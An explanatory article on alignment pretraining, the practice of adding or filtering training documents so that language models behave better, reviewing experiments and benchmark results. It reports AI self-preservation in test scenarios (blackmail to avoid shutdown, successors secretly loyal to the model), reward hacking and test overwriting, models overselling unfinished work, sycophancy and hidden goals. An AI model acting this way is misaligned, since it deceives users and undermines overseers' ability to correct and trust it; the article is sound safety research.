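# Shaping an AI's dispositions through its pretraining data instead of grading its outputs

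## Training by prediction and training by graded outputs

Alignment pretraining means choosing or adding documents in a language model's training text so that the finished model behaves better. A developer might generate thousands of news articles and short stories in which AI systems stay honest under pressure, then add them to the web pages in the training text. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend. Most alignment work has focused on the last stages of training, where people or programs score the model's answers. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues propose choosing documents as a complement to those stages. Anthropic already trains its Claude models partly on such documents, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues explain in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). OpenAI has tested the approach on a model similar to its o4-mini (*How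 far does alignment midtraining generalize?*), and Google DeepMind has tested it on Gemini 3 Flash (*synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*).

Nobody has to judge the model's own answers in this training step, so the method may be useful when AI systems do work that people cannot evaluate.

### The stages of training

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B with Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama outputs George W. Bush's name and then continues with text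 about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu outputs Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

Those later stages are post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate demonstrations, which are example conversations or tasks that show the desired response. Preference training follows, using comparisons between better and worse responses. Reinforcement learning comes next, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well.

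Midtraining comes between pretraining and post-training. The model still predicts the next token, but on a smaller, chosen set of documents. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024 and has no agreed, precise definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses a working definition based on size, in which midtraining uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Mo, Shi and colleagues, found that the stage is widely used, mostly to raise data quality and extend the length of text a model can handle.

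The Allen Institute for AI released the data and checkpoints for every stage of training its Olmo 3 models, which makes it possible to compare the stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and a further 50 or 100 billion to extend the context length. Post-training took about 45 billion, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days, including a day and a half for midtraining and about nine days for post-training. Other developers divide training differently. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* also covers an open model with 8 trillion tokens of pretraining and 3.2 trillion in the stages that the paper groups as midtraining.

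The share of training compute that goes to post-training is growing. Lambert estimates that it was roughly 5% for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and expects reinforcement learning to take an increasing share. This matters for document training because what a model learns from its documents has to persist through the training that follows.

Researchers use several names for nearly the same procedure. "Alignment midtraining" means alignment pretraining done during midtraining. "Synthetic document finetuning" means training an existing model on texts that another language model wrote to resemble ordinary pretraining material. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which applies the method to compassion for animals, treats the two as mechanically equivalent. "Document training" can serve as a general term for all of these, at any stage of training.

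### Two objectives

Pretraining and midtraining share one objective. The developer takes a document made up of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, in view of the tokens before it. A token that the model had rated at 90% adds about 0.1 to the loss. A token it had rated at 1% adds about 4.6. The document is its own answer key, and the model writes nothing during this step: it only assigns probabilities to a text that already exists. Training on demonstrations uses the same loss, as Lambert explains, with conversations in place of articles.

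Reinforcement learning works on text that the model itself has produced. Write π for the probability that the model gives a particular response to a prompt, and R for the score of that response. The developer wants to raise the average score J, which is the sum of π · R over all possible responses. To do so, the developer needs the gradient of J, meaning the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. No one can sum over every possible response, but the identity ∇π = π · ∇ log π turns the sum into an average that sampling can estimate:

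∇J = E[ R · ∇ log π ]

For example, the model might write four answers to a programming problem, of which two pass the tests and score 1 and two fail and score 0. A common refinement is to subtract from each score the average of the other three, which gives the passing answers a weight of +2/3 and the failing ones −2/3. The update makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. The model then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

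The two rules are similar, because lowering L also moves the parameters along the gradient of a log probability, here that of the document. Training by prediction is in effect the second rule applied to someone else's text, with R fixed at 1. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own outputs and a number, R, that rates them. Since R is only a number, a response produces the same update whether it is good or the grader mistook it for good.

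A drawback of training without R is that the prediction loss doesn't measure how the model behaves when people use it. A developer who trains a model on stories about honest AI systems makes it better at predicting such stories, but has to check afterwards whether it has also become more honest.

### When the scores go wrong

Scores come from people, programs, or other models. In the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as R. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". One well-known failure is sycophancy. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model validate users' grandest claims about themselves. Preference data can reinforce this habit when people rate support above accuracy.

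*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) shows that human approval can be a poor guide to correctness. It compares training on an imperfect reward with training on an oracle that rewards only correct answers or programs that pass every test. Under the imperfect reward, the model learned to persuade human evaluators even when it was wrong. Under the oracle, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, this was partly because the model hadn't been trained to explain itself well, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure when an explanation was unconvincing.

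More recent reports suggest that the problem did not go away as models improved. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes long experience with two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on large and hard-to-check tasks. The models oversold unfinished work, and the apparent quality of their outputs improved faster than the actual quality. The author attributes this mainly to how developers grade such tasks in reinforcement learning, though this is an outsider's guess. He expected much of the behaviour to fade within a year, except on the tasks that are hardest to check. In a smaller example, OpenAI researchers asked a model late in its reinforcement learning for a random odd number, and it answered 4 after they left in view a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewards even numbers.

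Programs can settle some of these cases. A proof checker can verify a formal proof that no person could follow line by line. Tests can catch broken code, although models sometimes learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, and OpenAI uses deliberately impossible coding tasks to detect this. No such checker exists for a long plan, a research judgement or an argument that a new system is safe. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* attributes the difficulty to the loss of ground truth. A person who can read a transcript and see what went wrong can correct it and try again, but cannot rely on doing so when overseeing a system smarter than themselves.

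*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers AI agents that do alignment research, whose solutions may rest on arguments humans cannot evaluate. It names two leading candidates for training these agents. Scalable oversight extends people's ability to judge, for instance with help from other AI systems. Generalisation means training on what people can check and relying on what the model learns to carry over to what they cannot. Document training relies on generalisation, since people can read a story about an AI system that reports its own mistake even if they could not check the work of the model that learns from it.

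### What counts as a graded output

A graded output is something the model produced that a person, program or other model has scored, with the score then used to train the model. Document training uses no graded outputs in the training step itself, but people and models still evaluate material at other stages, such as when selecting the documents or running reinforcement learning afterwards.

Training can use the ordinary prediction loss and still count as training on graded outputs. In rejection sampling, for example, a developer has the model write many responses, scores them, and trains it on the best ones with that loss. This counts because the scores decided which of its own responses the model would learn from. A demonstration that a person wrote from scratch involves no graded output, even if the text is identical to a response the model wrote.

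### Dispositions, personas and constitutions

A developer who uses document training hopes to give the model a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones absent from training. For example, a model might have a disposition against falsifying logs if it declines to do so when the company, the kind of log and the reason to cheat are all new to it, but not if it declines only because it has seen that exact log before.

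A language model's dispositions belong to a persona, the character it enacts when it produces text. A base model can write as a villain or a nurse, and a prompt such as "You are an AI assistant" selects which character it enacts. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of good and bad behaviour that a base model produces under such a prompt. Alignment pretraining aims to shift that distribution before post-training begins.

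The target usually comes from a constitution or model spec, a developer's written description of how its model should behave and why. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the spec's core as a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) contrast setting clear rules with cultivating judgement, and trace some of the differences between the two companies' texts to that contrast. The standard way to teach either approach is through demonstrations, which Li and colleagues consider insufficient because the same examples can fit several underlying principles.

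### The agentic misalignment test

Many experiments on document training use a test that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025. In its fictional workplace scenarios, a model acts as an agent with access to a company's email and often has a goal written into its instructions. The model learns from the messages that the company may replace it or shut it down, and finds a harmful way to prevent this. In the best-known scenario, the man responsible for wiping the system is having an affair, and the agent can blackmail him. In other versions, it can leak confidential data, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The score is the share of runs in which the model does the harmful thing. Li and colleagues started with two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, that scored 68% and 54%, while Kutasov and colleagues report 0% for Claude Opus 4.5. A low score can be misleading because the scenarios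 are public and a newer model may have read about them, so Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose pretraining predated the test's release.

### Three ways to change the documents

A developer who wants to change a model's dispositions through its pretraining data can remove documents, add synthetic ones, or give more weight to real ones. The total training loss is the sum of w(d) · L(d) over all documents, where w(d) is the number of times document d appears in the training mix and L(d) is the model's loss on that document. Removing an unwanted document sets its w(d) to zero, giving a real document more weight raises its w(d), and adding a synthetic document adds a new term to the sum.

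Tice and colleagues tried using a blocklist to remove discussion of AI and depictions of hostile non-human minds in fiction, such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data, which suggests that a list broad enough to catch the bad examples also catches much ordinary writing about AI. They also generated synthetic research papers, news stories, textbook chapters and film plots in which an AI system faces a tempting choice. Synthetic documents can cover any situation a developer thinks of, including ones that no real author has written about.

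Developers routinely give some real documents more weight for other purposes. Ettinger and colleagues used "quality-aware upsampling" to favour better documents when building Olmo 3. A developer could favour accounts of well-behaved AI systems in the same way, if enough such accounts exist. Tice and colleagues use "upsampling" differently, to mean adding synthetic documents.

### The questions that decide whether it works

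The evidence so far is mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) lists earlier work in which training on documents about a constitution improved behaviour and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but also work in which the effects tended to disappear during training for reasoning. Such different results are easier to interpret by examining each step between the documents and the model's behaviour separately.

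The first questions are why training on text about AI should change what a model does, as well as what it can say about AI, and whether it still does so when nothing else in training varies. If it does, the next questions are what the documents should contain and how much human or automated judgement goes into producing them. After that, the question is what happens in post-training. The documents may change what a model learns from later demonstrations, and reinforcement learning may preserve or erode that change.

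A model trained on such documents may learn how a good AI system would act without becoming disposed to act that way. It may behave well in situations like those the documents describe but badly in unforeseen ones. An amount of text that changes a small model's dispositions may have little effect on a large one's. Developers also need a way to tell whether a model has acquired a disposition, which is hardest for work they cannot check. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise the documents as an attempt to shape it and discount them.

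## How a text about AI can change how a model behaves

Training a model on text about honest AI systems may make the model itself more honest, although the prediction loss doesn't require this. The usual explanation has four steps. First, the model is trained on statements about AI systems, such as a news report in which a company's AI agent admits to a billing error. Second, it stores what these statements have in common as knowledge, just as it stores facts about French geography. Third, a developer later uses a prompt that identifies the model as an AI assistant. Fourth, the model continues the text as it predicts an AI assistant would. Because this continuation consists of real answers and commands, the model's predictions about how AI systems behave shape its own behaviour.

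Language models plainly learn facts from text. It is less obvious that a model will use a description it learned in training when the prompt doesn't repeat it, or that it will apply the description to itself.

### Acting on a description

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) studied this ability under the name out-of-context reasoning. A model reasons out of context when it recalls facts from training and uses them to respond to a prompt that isn't directly about them. In-context learning instead relies on instructions or examples in the prompt itself.

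The researchers invented seven chatbots and trained models on descriptions of them. For example, Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark responds to a country's name with its calling code. The training text included no examples of the chatbots' replies. The researchers then asked a model to reply as Pangolin to an English question, without writing out any reasoning first, and checked whether the reply was in German.

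Before this training, the largest GPT-3 model followed the descriptions 2% of the time. After training on 300 copies of each description, it scored 6% or less, a change the researchers attributed to noise. Training on 300 different wordings of each, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised the score to 17%. That is still low, given that GPT-3 could already do tasks such as answering in German. Even the smallest models could recite the descriptions in response to new prompts, but larger models were better at acting on them.

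The order in which a statement presents information also matters. After training on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014", a model does not supply Smith's name when asked to complete a sentence about who the mayor was. If the same holds for dispositions, documents should mention the AI system first and then describe its conduct, because a prompt that says "You are an AI assistant" identifies the system and the model must then produce the conduct.

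In a further experiment, Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write film reviews as Pangolin. The reward was a score between 0 and 1 for positive sentiment, plus 10 if the review was in German, although the prompt was in English and didn't mention German. A model already trained on text describing Pangolin soon answered in German 88% of the time, with an average reward of 9.16. A model trained on the same text without the Pangolin descriptions never found the bonus, and its reward levelled off at 0.94. The descriptions had therefore changed which behaviour reinforcement learning produced. Afterwards the first model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the behaviour no longer depended on the description of Pangolin.

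### Documents that describe reward hacking

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, studied a behaviour that worries developers, in which a model gets a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two collections of documents. One described a fictional world in which Claude is driven to maximise reward and often hacks, and the other described a world in which Claude follows the user's intent and never hacks. The documents discussed reward hacking but never demonstrated it. Both collections used the relevant vocabulary about equally often, so exposure to the words alone could not easily explain a difference in their effects.

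The researchers trained base models on one of the two collections, then gave them office-like tasks that tempted them to cut corners. Another model judged whether each response was a hack and whether the tested model's private notes contained reasoning about how to maximise reward. The table gives results for the two most capable models, the largest of an internal series ("XL") and a version of Claude Haiku.

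| Model and measure | Before | After "Claude hacks" documents | After "Claude never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Most of the results fit the same pattern, even though the training text contained no examples of hacks. But in the second-largest model of the series, the "Claude hacks" documents did not increase hacking, and the researchers don't know why. Some of the criteria were also vague, such as whether a response used pretentious language.

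In the XL model, the documents about a well-behaved Claude reduced hacking but raised reward-seeking reasoning from 0.5% to 2.2%. Some of these documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward, and the model seems to have learned that motive along with the behaviour. A developer who measured only hacking would have missed this.

More serious misbehaviour stayed rare. After a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, the Haiku model trained on "Claude hacks" documents tried to overwrite the tests for its code in 0.09% of cases, against 0.02% for a model trained on neither collection. More realistic post-training removed this increase and nearly all of the increase in deception. Smaller effects on hacking and sycophancy survived some kinds of post-training but not others. In another experiment, post-training had reduced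 reward-seeking to very low levels in all the models. When the researchers then rewarded hacking, the models trained on the "Claude hacks" documents became much more reward-seeking than the rest. The documents may therefore have affected what the models would readily learn, even when their behaviour looked normal.

Hu and colleagues present these results as preliminary. The two collections of training text were large, at 92 million and 150 million tokens, and each was repeated three times. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens. The training also made the models somewhat worse at writing correct code.

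### Personas as the link

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of why such descriptions work. A base model has to predict text by and about people, so it learns to represent characters. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. On this account, an article about AI assistants and a demonstration of a good answer both give the model evidence about what the Assistant is like.

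In simplified form, the account says that

P(act | context) = Σ P(persona | context) · P(act | persona)

where the sum runs over all the personas the model can enact. The first factor is how likely the model finds each persona in the current context, and the second is how likely that persona is to take the action in the situation at hand.

Suppose an AI agent discovers an error in a report that it has already sent, and may hide it. To keep the sum short, assume (with invented numbers) that the model knows only two AI characters, a candid one that hides the error 2% of the time and a scheming one that hides it 70% of the time. If the words "You are an AI assistant" make the candid character 80% likely, the chance that the agent hides the error is

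0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.156

or about 16%. Now suppose that documents about candid AI systems raise the candid character's probability to 95%. The chance falls to

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.054

or about 5%, although neither character has changed. Documents could also make the candid character itself more reliable. Halving its 2% would help only a little, bringing the total down to about 4.5%, because most of the remaining risk comes from the scheming character. And if something in a conversation made the scheming character 50% likely, the chance of hiding the error would jump to 36%.

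Post-training fits into the same calculation. Marks and colleagues discuss the view that fine-tuning works roughly like Bayesian updating, in which training on a response raises the probability of every persona that would have given it:

new P(persona) ∝ old P(persona) · P(response | persona)

The candid character would admit an error 98% of the time and the scheming one 30%, so a demonstration in which the assistant admits an error would raise the probability of the candid character from 80% to about 93%. A demonstration in which the assistant gives a good soup recipe would leave that probability at 80%, because both characters would give one. Post-training may therefore leave the starting probabilities mostly unchanged if much of it consists of tasks that a scheming assistant would do just as well. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this view is too strong, but it shows why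 the starting probabilities could matter.

The account helps make sense of why models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests sometimes go on to express a wish to harm humans, a result researchers call emergent misalignment. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so the training favours malicious characters. When the training prompts ask for insecure code, the same code is no longer evidence of malice, and the wider misbehaviour doesn't appear. As further evidence, Marks and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that controls much of this misbehaviour and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

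Text about AI in particular can visibly affect what a model writes. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Claude's post-training probably didn't reward that goal. Because the phrase implied that Claude had a secret goal, the result is weak evidence of what Claude would do unprompted, but it suggests that the model draws on writing about AI when it has to fill in the details of an AI character.

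A model can also adopt a persona from facts that never mention that persona. Betley and colleagues (December 2025) trained a model on harmless details about a person, such as a favourite soup or composer. The details matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed the researcher Owain Evans about the result for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in 2026, notes that the data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit. *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes personas as bundles of traits that are correlated in pretraining data, which would explain how learning a taste in music could lead a model to adopt an identity. Training a model on a few admirable traits might likewise lead it to adopt others. But a developer who checks documents one at a time for harmful statements could miss what they imply together.

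Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the persona account is. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a dice problem, which Claude prefers, and a script for poisoning a city's water. The model completed the message with the coin result that selected the dice problem 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. In such tests, its base model typically produced the two results about equally often. The model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text outside the Assistant's own turns. Marks and colleagues also think that much larger amounts of reinforcement learning could produce goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no persona, though they saw no sign in 2025 that the account was becoming less predictive. Stories about good AI systems would presumably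 influence such behaviour less.

### From simulators to self-fulfilling misalignment

The idea that language models play characters is older than ChatGPT. In September 2022, a writer called Janus argued in the essay *Simulators* that models like GPT are simulators, which can produce the words of a character with goals without having those goals themselves. As Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* recounts, Janus argued that these models fit none of the designs for advanced AI that theorists had spent years debating, such as the oracle, which answers questions.

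Three years later, *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) discussed the assistant character and its history. According to one commenter, the essay's core insight is that developers built the character from "a highly underspecified starting point" and that what people say about language models filled in part of the rest. What people say includes warnings that AI will turn against humanity. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with most of the essay but doubted that such warnings have much effect, because he expects post-training to outweigh them.

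Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had already named this worry "self-fulfilling misalignment". In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), Turner argued that training a powerful model to predict a blog post about the bad goals of powerful models makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. Turner called for a dataset to measure the effect in existing models, then small-scale comparisons of remedies and, if the results were encouraging, large-scale trials at an AI company.

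Readers raised several objections. Turner had cited an analysis of which training texts most influenced a model's statement that it would prefer to stay switched on. The most influential was a script about HAL 9000, but Bronson Schoen pointed out that the next was a story about a man dying of thirst who meets a snake. A model can evidently learn about self-preservation from stories about people, so removing fictional AI villains would not remove the concept. Another reader expected sufficiently capable systems to rediscover deception on their own. Turner replied that a model can know what deception is without having learned to expect it of AI systems, and that the aim was never to keep models ignorant.

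Daniel Kokotajlo worried that people would use the hypothesis to blame those who warn about AI. Turner then added a note saying that developers should change how they train AI systems and leave human conversations alone.

Turner thought experiments like that of Hu and colleagues already provided similar evidence, and wanted to know whether the effect stays strong when such text is scattered through ordinary pretraining data. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner calls self-fulfilling misalignment still "pretty hypothetical". Tice and colleagues tested it directly by varying only the text about AI in models' training data.

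### Which AI the model takes itself to be

Pretraining text describes many AI systems, including HAL 9000, Amazon's Alexa, ChatGPT and the hypothetical scheming AIs in safety research. The mechanism doesn't determine which of them a model will identify as. Berglund and colleagues compare the problem to amnesia. If Brad Pitt forgot who he was and read that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine, he wouldn't look for it until he realized that he might be Brad Pitt.

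Models sometimes identify with the wrong character. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 referred to Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from Anthropic's published experiments on misaligned AI, as though the story described the model's own training. Marks and colleagues describe another Claude model that ran a vending-machine business and promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a blazer and tie. That model seems to have drawn on a human character.

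A model can more easily connect a document to itself if the document names it. Berglund and colleagues also trained models on separate texts stating that a company called Latent had released Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German, then tested them with prompts that asked for Latent's AI assistant. The best model scored only 9% across such tasks. Hu and colleagues wrote about Claude by name, so a model that knows it is Claude doesn't need to make this extra link. With a story about an invented AI, the model has to work out that the story applies to it.

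Descriptions of AI also conflict. In another experiment by Berglund and colleagues, two fictional news sources gave different accounts of the same chatbots, and one was right 75% of the time. Asked about new chatbots, GPT-3 repeated that source's account in 92% of cases. This tested only what the model recalled. Early tests of which source it would act on were inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would act on a careful article about AI rather than a horror story.

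There may be no suitable character to choose for some traits developers want. Marks and colleagues mention two that are rare in fiction: comfort with being switched off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. They suggest adding documents that explicitly describe a character with such traits.

Janus, commenting on nostalgebraist's essay, argues that earlier language models influence later ones more than any particular discussion of AI does. One example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in 2023 for hostile messages. If a new model started acting like Sydney, its developer could penalise every mention of the name. Janus expects this would teach the model to hide the resemblance, and would prefer to train it to acknowledge Sydney's influence while understanding that it is a different model and can behave differently.

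## An experiment that varied only what models read about AI

Hu and colleagues had trained existing models on a concentrated set of documents about Claude. Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch, mixed documents about AI into ordinary web text, and kept almost everything else the same. Any large difference in the models' behaviour should therefore come from the documents about AI.

### The four models

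Each model has 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and cost about $35,000 to train. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining used another 50 billion, mostly longer or higher-quality documents, plus a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarise the models with the later test's format.

The researchers compared four versions:

- The unfiltered model learned from the web text as it was.
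- The filtered model learned from the same text without most of its discussion of AI.
- The bad-AI model learned from the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems choose harmful actions.
- The good-AI model learned from the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems face the same kinds of choices and act well.

In the last two versions, synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens: 5 billion in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining.

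The filter, the blocklist described earlier, removed any document containing a term such as "OpenAI" or "RLHF". It also removed documents that combined a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", with a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The researchers tested the list on 529 documents they labelled by hand. They wanted it to catch all 230 that showed AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while removing less than a tenth of the training data. To keep the total at 500 billion tokens, they repeated some of the remaining documents.

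### The test questions

The test has 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from published material on AI safety, with 2,671 based on articles, essays and podcast transcripts and 1,503 on a textbook. In one of the article-based scenarios, the model has to design its own successor. It can design one that follows the developers' specification, or one that only appears to follow it but is loyal to the model's own values. The misaligned action usually offers the AI some advantage, such as more resources or protection from shutdown.

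For each article question, other language models wrote an average of 2,815 documents in which an AI in a similar scenario acts well and 2,780 in which it acts badly. The researchers instructed these models to explain why the AI preferred its choice and rejected the alternative, without repeating the wording of either option. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

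To check the questions, the researchers gave them to GPT-5.2. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The intended answers are therefore mostly clear, but a few are debatable. In one question, the answer counted as aligned is for an AI to share safety information through a channel it isn't authorised to use.

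### Results before post-training

The table gives the share of questions on which each base model, told that it was an AI, chose the misaligned action.

| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Bad-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Good-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The good-AI documents had by far the largest effect, and their effect on the textbook questions was almost as large in absolute terms. The bad-AI documents raised the rate by six points on the questions they matched and had no effect on the others.

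The filtered model's result is the most direct evidence for Turner's worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, because it concerns text written by people. Ordinary web discussion of AI made the model trained on it more likely to choose the misaligned action. It is unclear from this result which part of that discussion was responsible, since the filter removed fiction, safety research and everyday technical writing together.

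The two-character sum from the previous section gives a sense of how large these changes are. Suppose again that a candid character misbehaves 2% of the time and a scheming one 70%, and let p be the probability of the candid character. For the unfiltered model,

p × 0.02 + (1 − p) × 0.70 = 0.45

which gives p ≈ 0.37. Replacing 0.45 with the good-AI model's 0.09 gives p ≈ 0.90. On these assumptions, the good-AI documents multiplied the odds of the candid character by about 15, while the bad-AI documents divided them by only about 1.5.

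The characters in this illustration are invented, and other explanations fit equally well. For example, the total would also fall to 9% if p stayed at 37% and the documents reduced the scheming character's rate of misbehaviour from 70% to 13%. The experiment can't show whether the documents changed which character the model enacts or how that character acts.

A model that guessed would score 50%, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance, but guessing can't explain the good-AI model's 9%. Small models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked every question in both orders. A model that always chose the first option would then score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for the first option, so part of its 45% may reflect confusion rather than an expectation that AI systems misbehave.

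### Why adding good examples beat removing bad ones

Filtering out text about AI removes bad examples of AI behaviour without adding good ones, and a model that has read almost nothing about AI has little basis for predicting what an AI assistant would do. On a separate personality test, the filtered model's answers moved towards chance. Tice and colleagues think this is probably because the model had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

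Many of the good-AI documents describe, often in detail, an AI that considers a harmful action and then rejects it. In one science fiction passage, an AI that has escaped human control simulates ways to secure its position, decides they would lead to endless conflict, and stops to examine its own goals. Training on such passages exposes a model to both the harmful option and its rejection. The researchers compare this with earlier findings that some exposure to toxic text can help a model learn what to avoid.

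The comparison was uneven, however, because the researchers designed the documents around the test questions. The filter removed writing about AI in general, and a filter can't be aimed at the test in the same way.

Combining filtering with the good-AI documents lowered the rate on article questions to 4%, compared with 9% for the documents alone. Most of that benefit disappeared after post-training. O'Brien, one of the researchers, later called the gain from filtering modest and said this was why the paper did not make filtering a central recommendation. Filtering also has a drawback that the test doesn't measure, since a model that knows little about AI may be less useful for work on AI safety.

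### Results after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. The researchers did not use reinforcement learning.

They also trained further versions to find out when the documents need to appear. Some were trained on the documents only during midtraining. Others were trained on them only at the very end of base-model training, in an extra billion tokens split evenly between synthetic documents and repeated midtraining data. Models in both groups were trained on about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, roughly a tenth as many as the main models. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the article questions. In the last column, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

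| Documents added | Before post-training | After, no such prompt | After, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| None, AI text filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Good AI, throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good AI, midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Good AI, at the very end | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Bad AI, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad AI, midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
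| Bad AI, at the very end | 74% | 46% | 43% |

With the prompt, the main good-AI model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. On the textbook questions, the rates were 7% and 31%. The documents therefore still had an effect after this post-training.

But the post-training was a weak comparison. Its safety examples mostly taught models to handle misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test is about deception and power-seeking. This mismatch may explain why the good-AI model got slightly worse after post-training when tested without the prompt, going from 9% to 13%. The researchers also tested Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, two models of similar size from the Allen Institute that hadn't seen these documents. With the same prompt, those models scored 8% and 13%. A developer can evidently reach a low score on this test without alignment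 pretraining, and the experiment doesn't show how much the documents would add to a stronger training process.

### How bad examples led to a better model

In the strangest result, the model trained throughout on documents about AIs behaving badly ended up better than the unfiltered model. It was worse before post-training, at 51% against 45%, but better afterwards with the prompt, at 21% against 34%.

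Tice and colleagues suggest that if a model sees a lot of bad behaviour early in training, that behaviour may be easier to target in post-training. A model that has learned to represent deception as a distinct thing can learn to avoid it from fewer examples than a model with only a vague idea of it. OpenAI offers a similar explanation for its finding that documents about badly behaved AI sometimes gave better results than documents about well-behaved AI.

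The wording of the documents may have contributed. Many are written as safety research and describe the AI's conduct as a failure. One describes an AI monitor that hides a security flaw to avoid an audit, then discusses how designers could prevent this. A model could learn from such a text both that AI systems deceive and that people consider this a fault.

Neither explanation accounts for the timing. When the researchers added the bad-AI documents only in midtraining or at the very end, the models stayed worse than the unfiltered one after post-training. If bad examples made bad behaviour easier to target, we might expect late examples to help too. The misalignment rate of the model trained on them throughout also dropped unexpectedly and sharply early in midtraining, although the share of bad-AI documents had not changed. The researchers found no obvious error in their set-up. They trained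 only one model this way, so the improvement could also be a quirk of that run and would be a poor reason for a developer to add stories about treacherous AI systems.

### When to add the documents

In base models, both good-AI and bad-AI documents had their largest effect when added at the end of training. Good-AI documents added then brought the rate down to 1%, compared with 9% when the model saw ten times as many of them throughout training. One likely reason is that a model's most recent training has had the least time to be overwritten.

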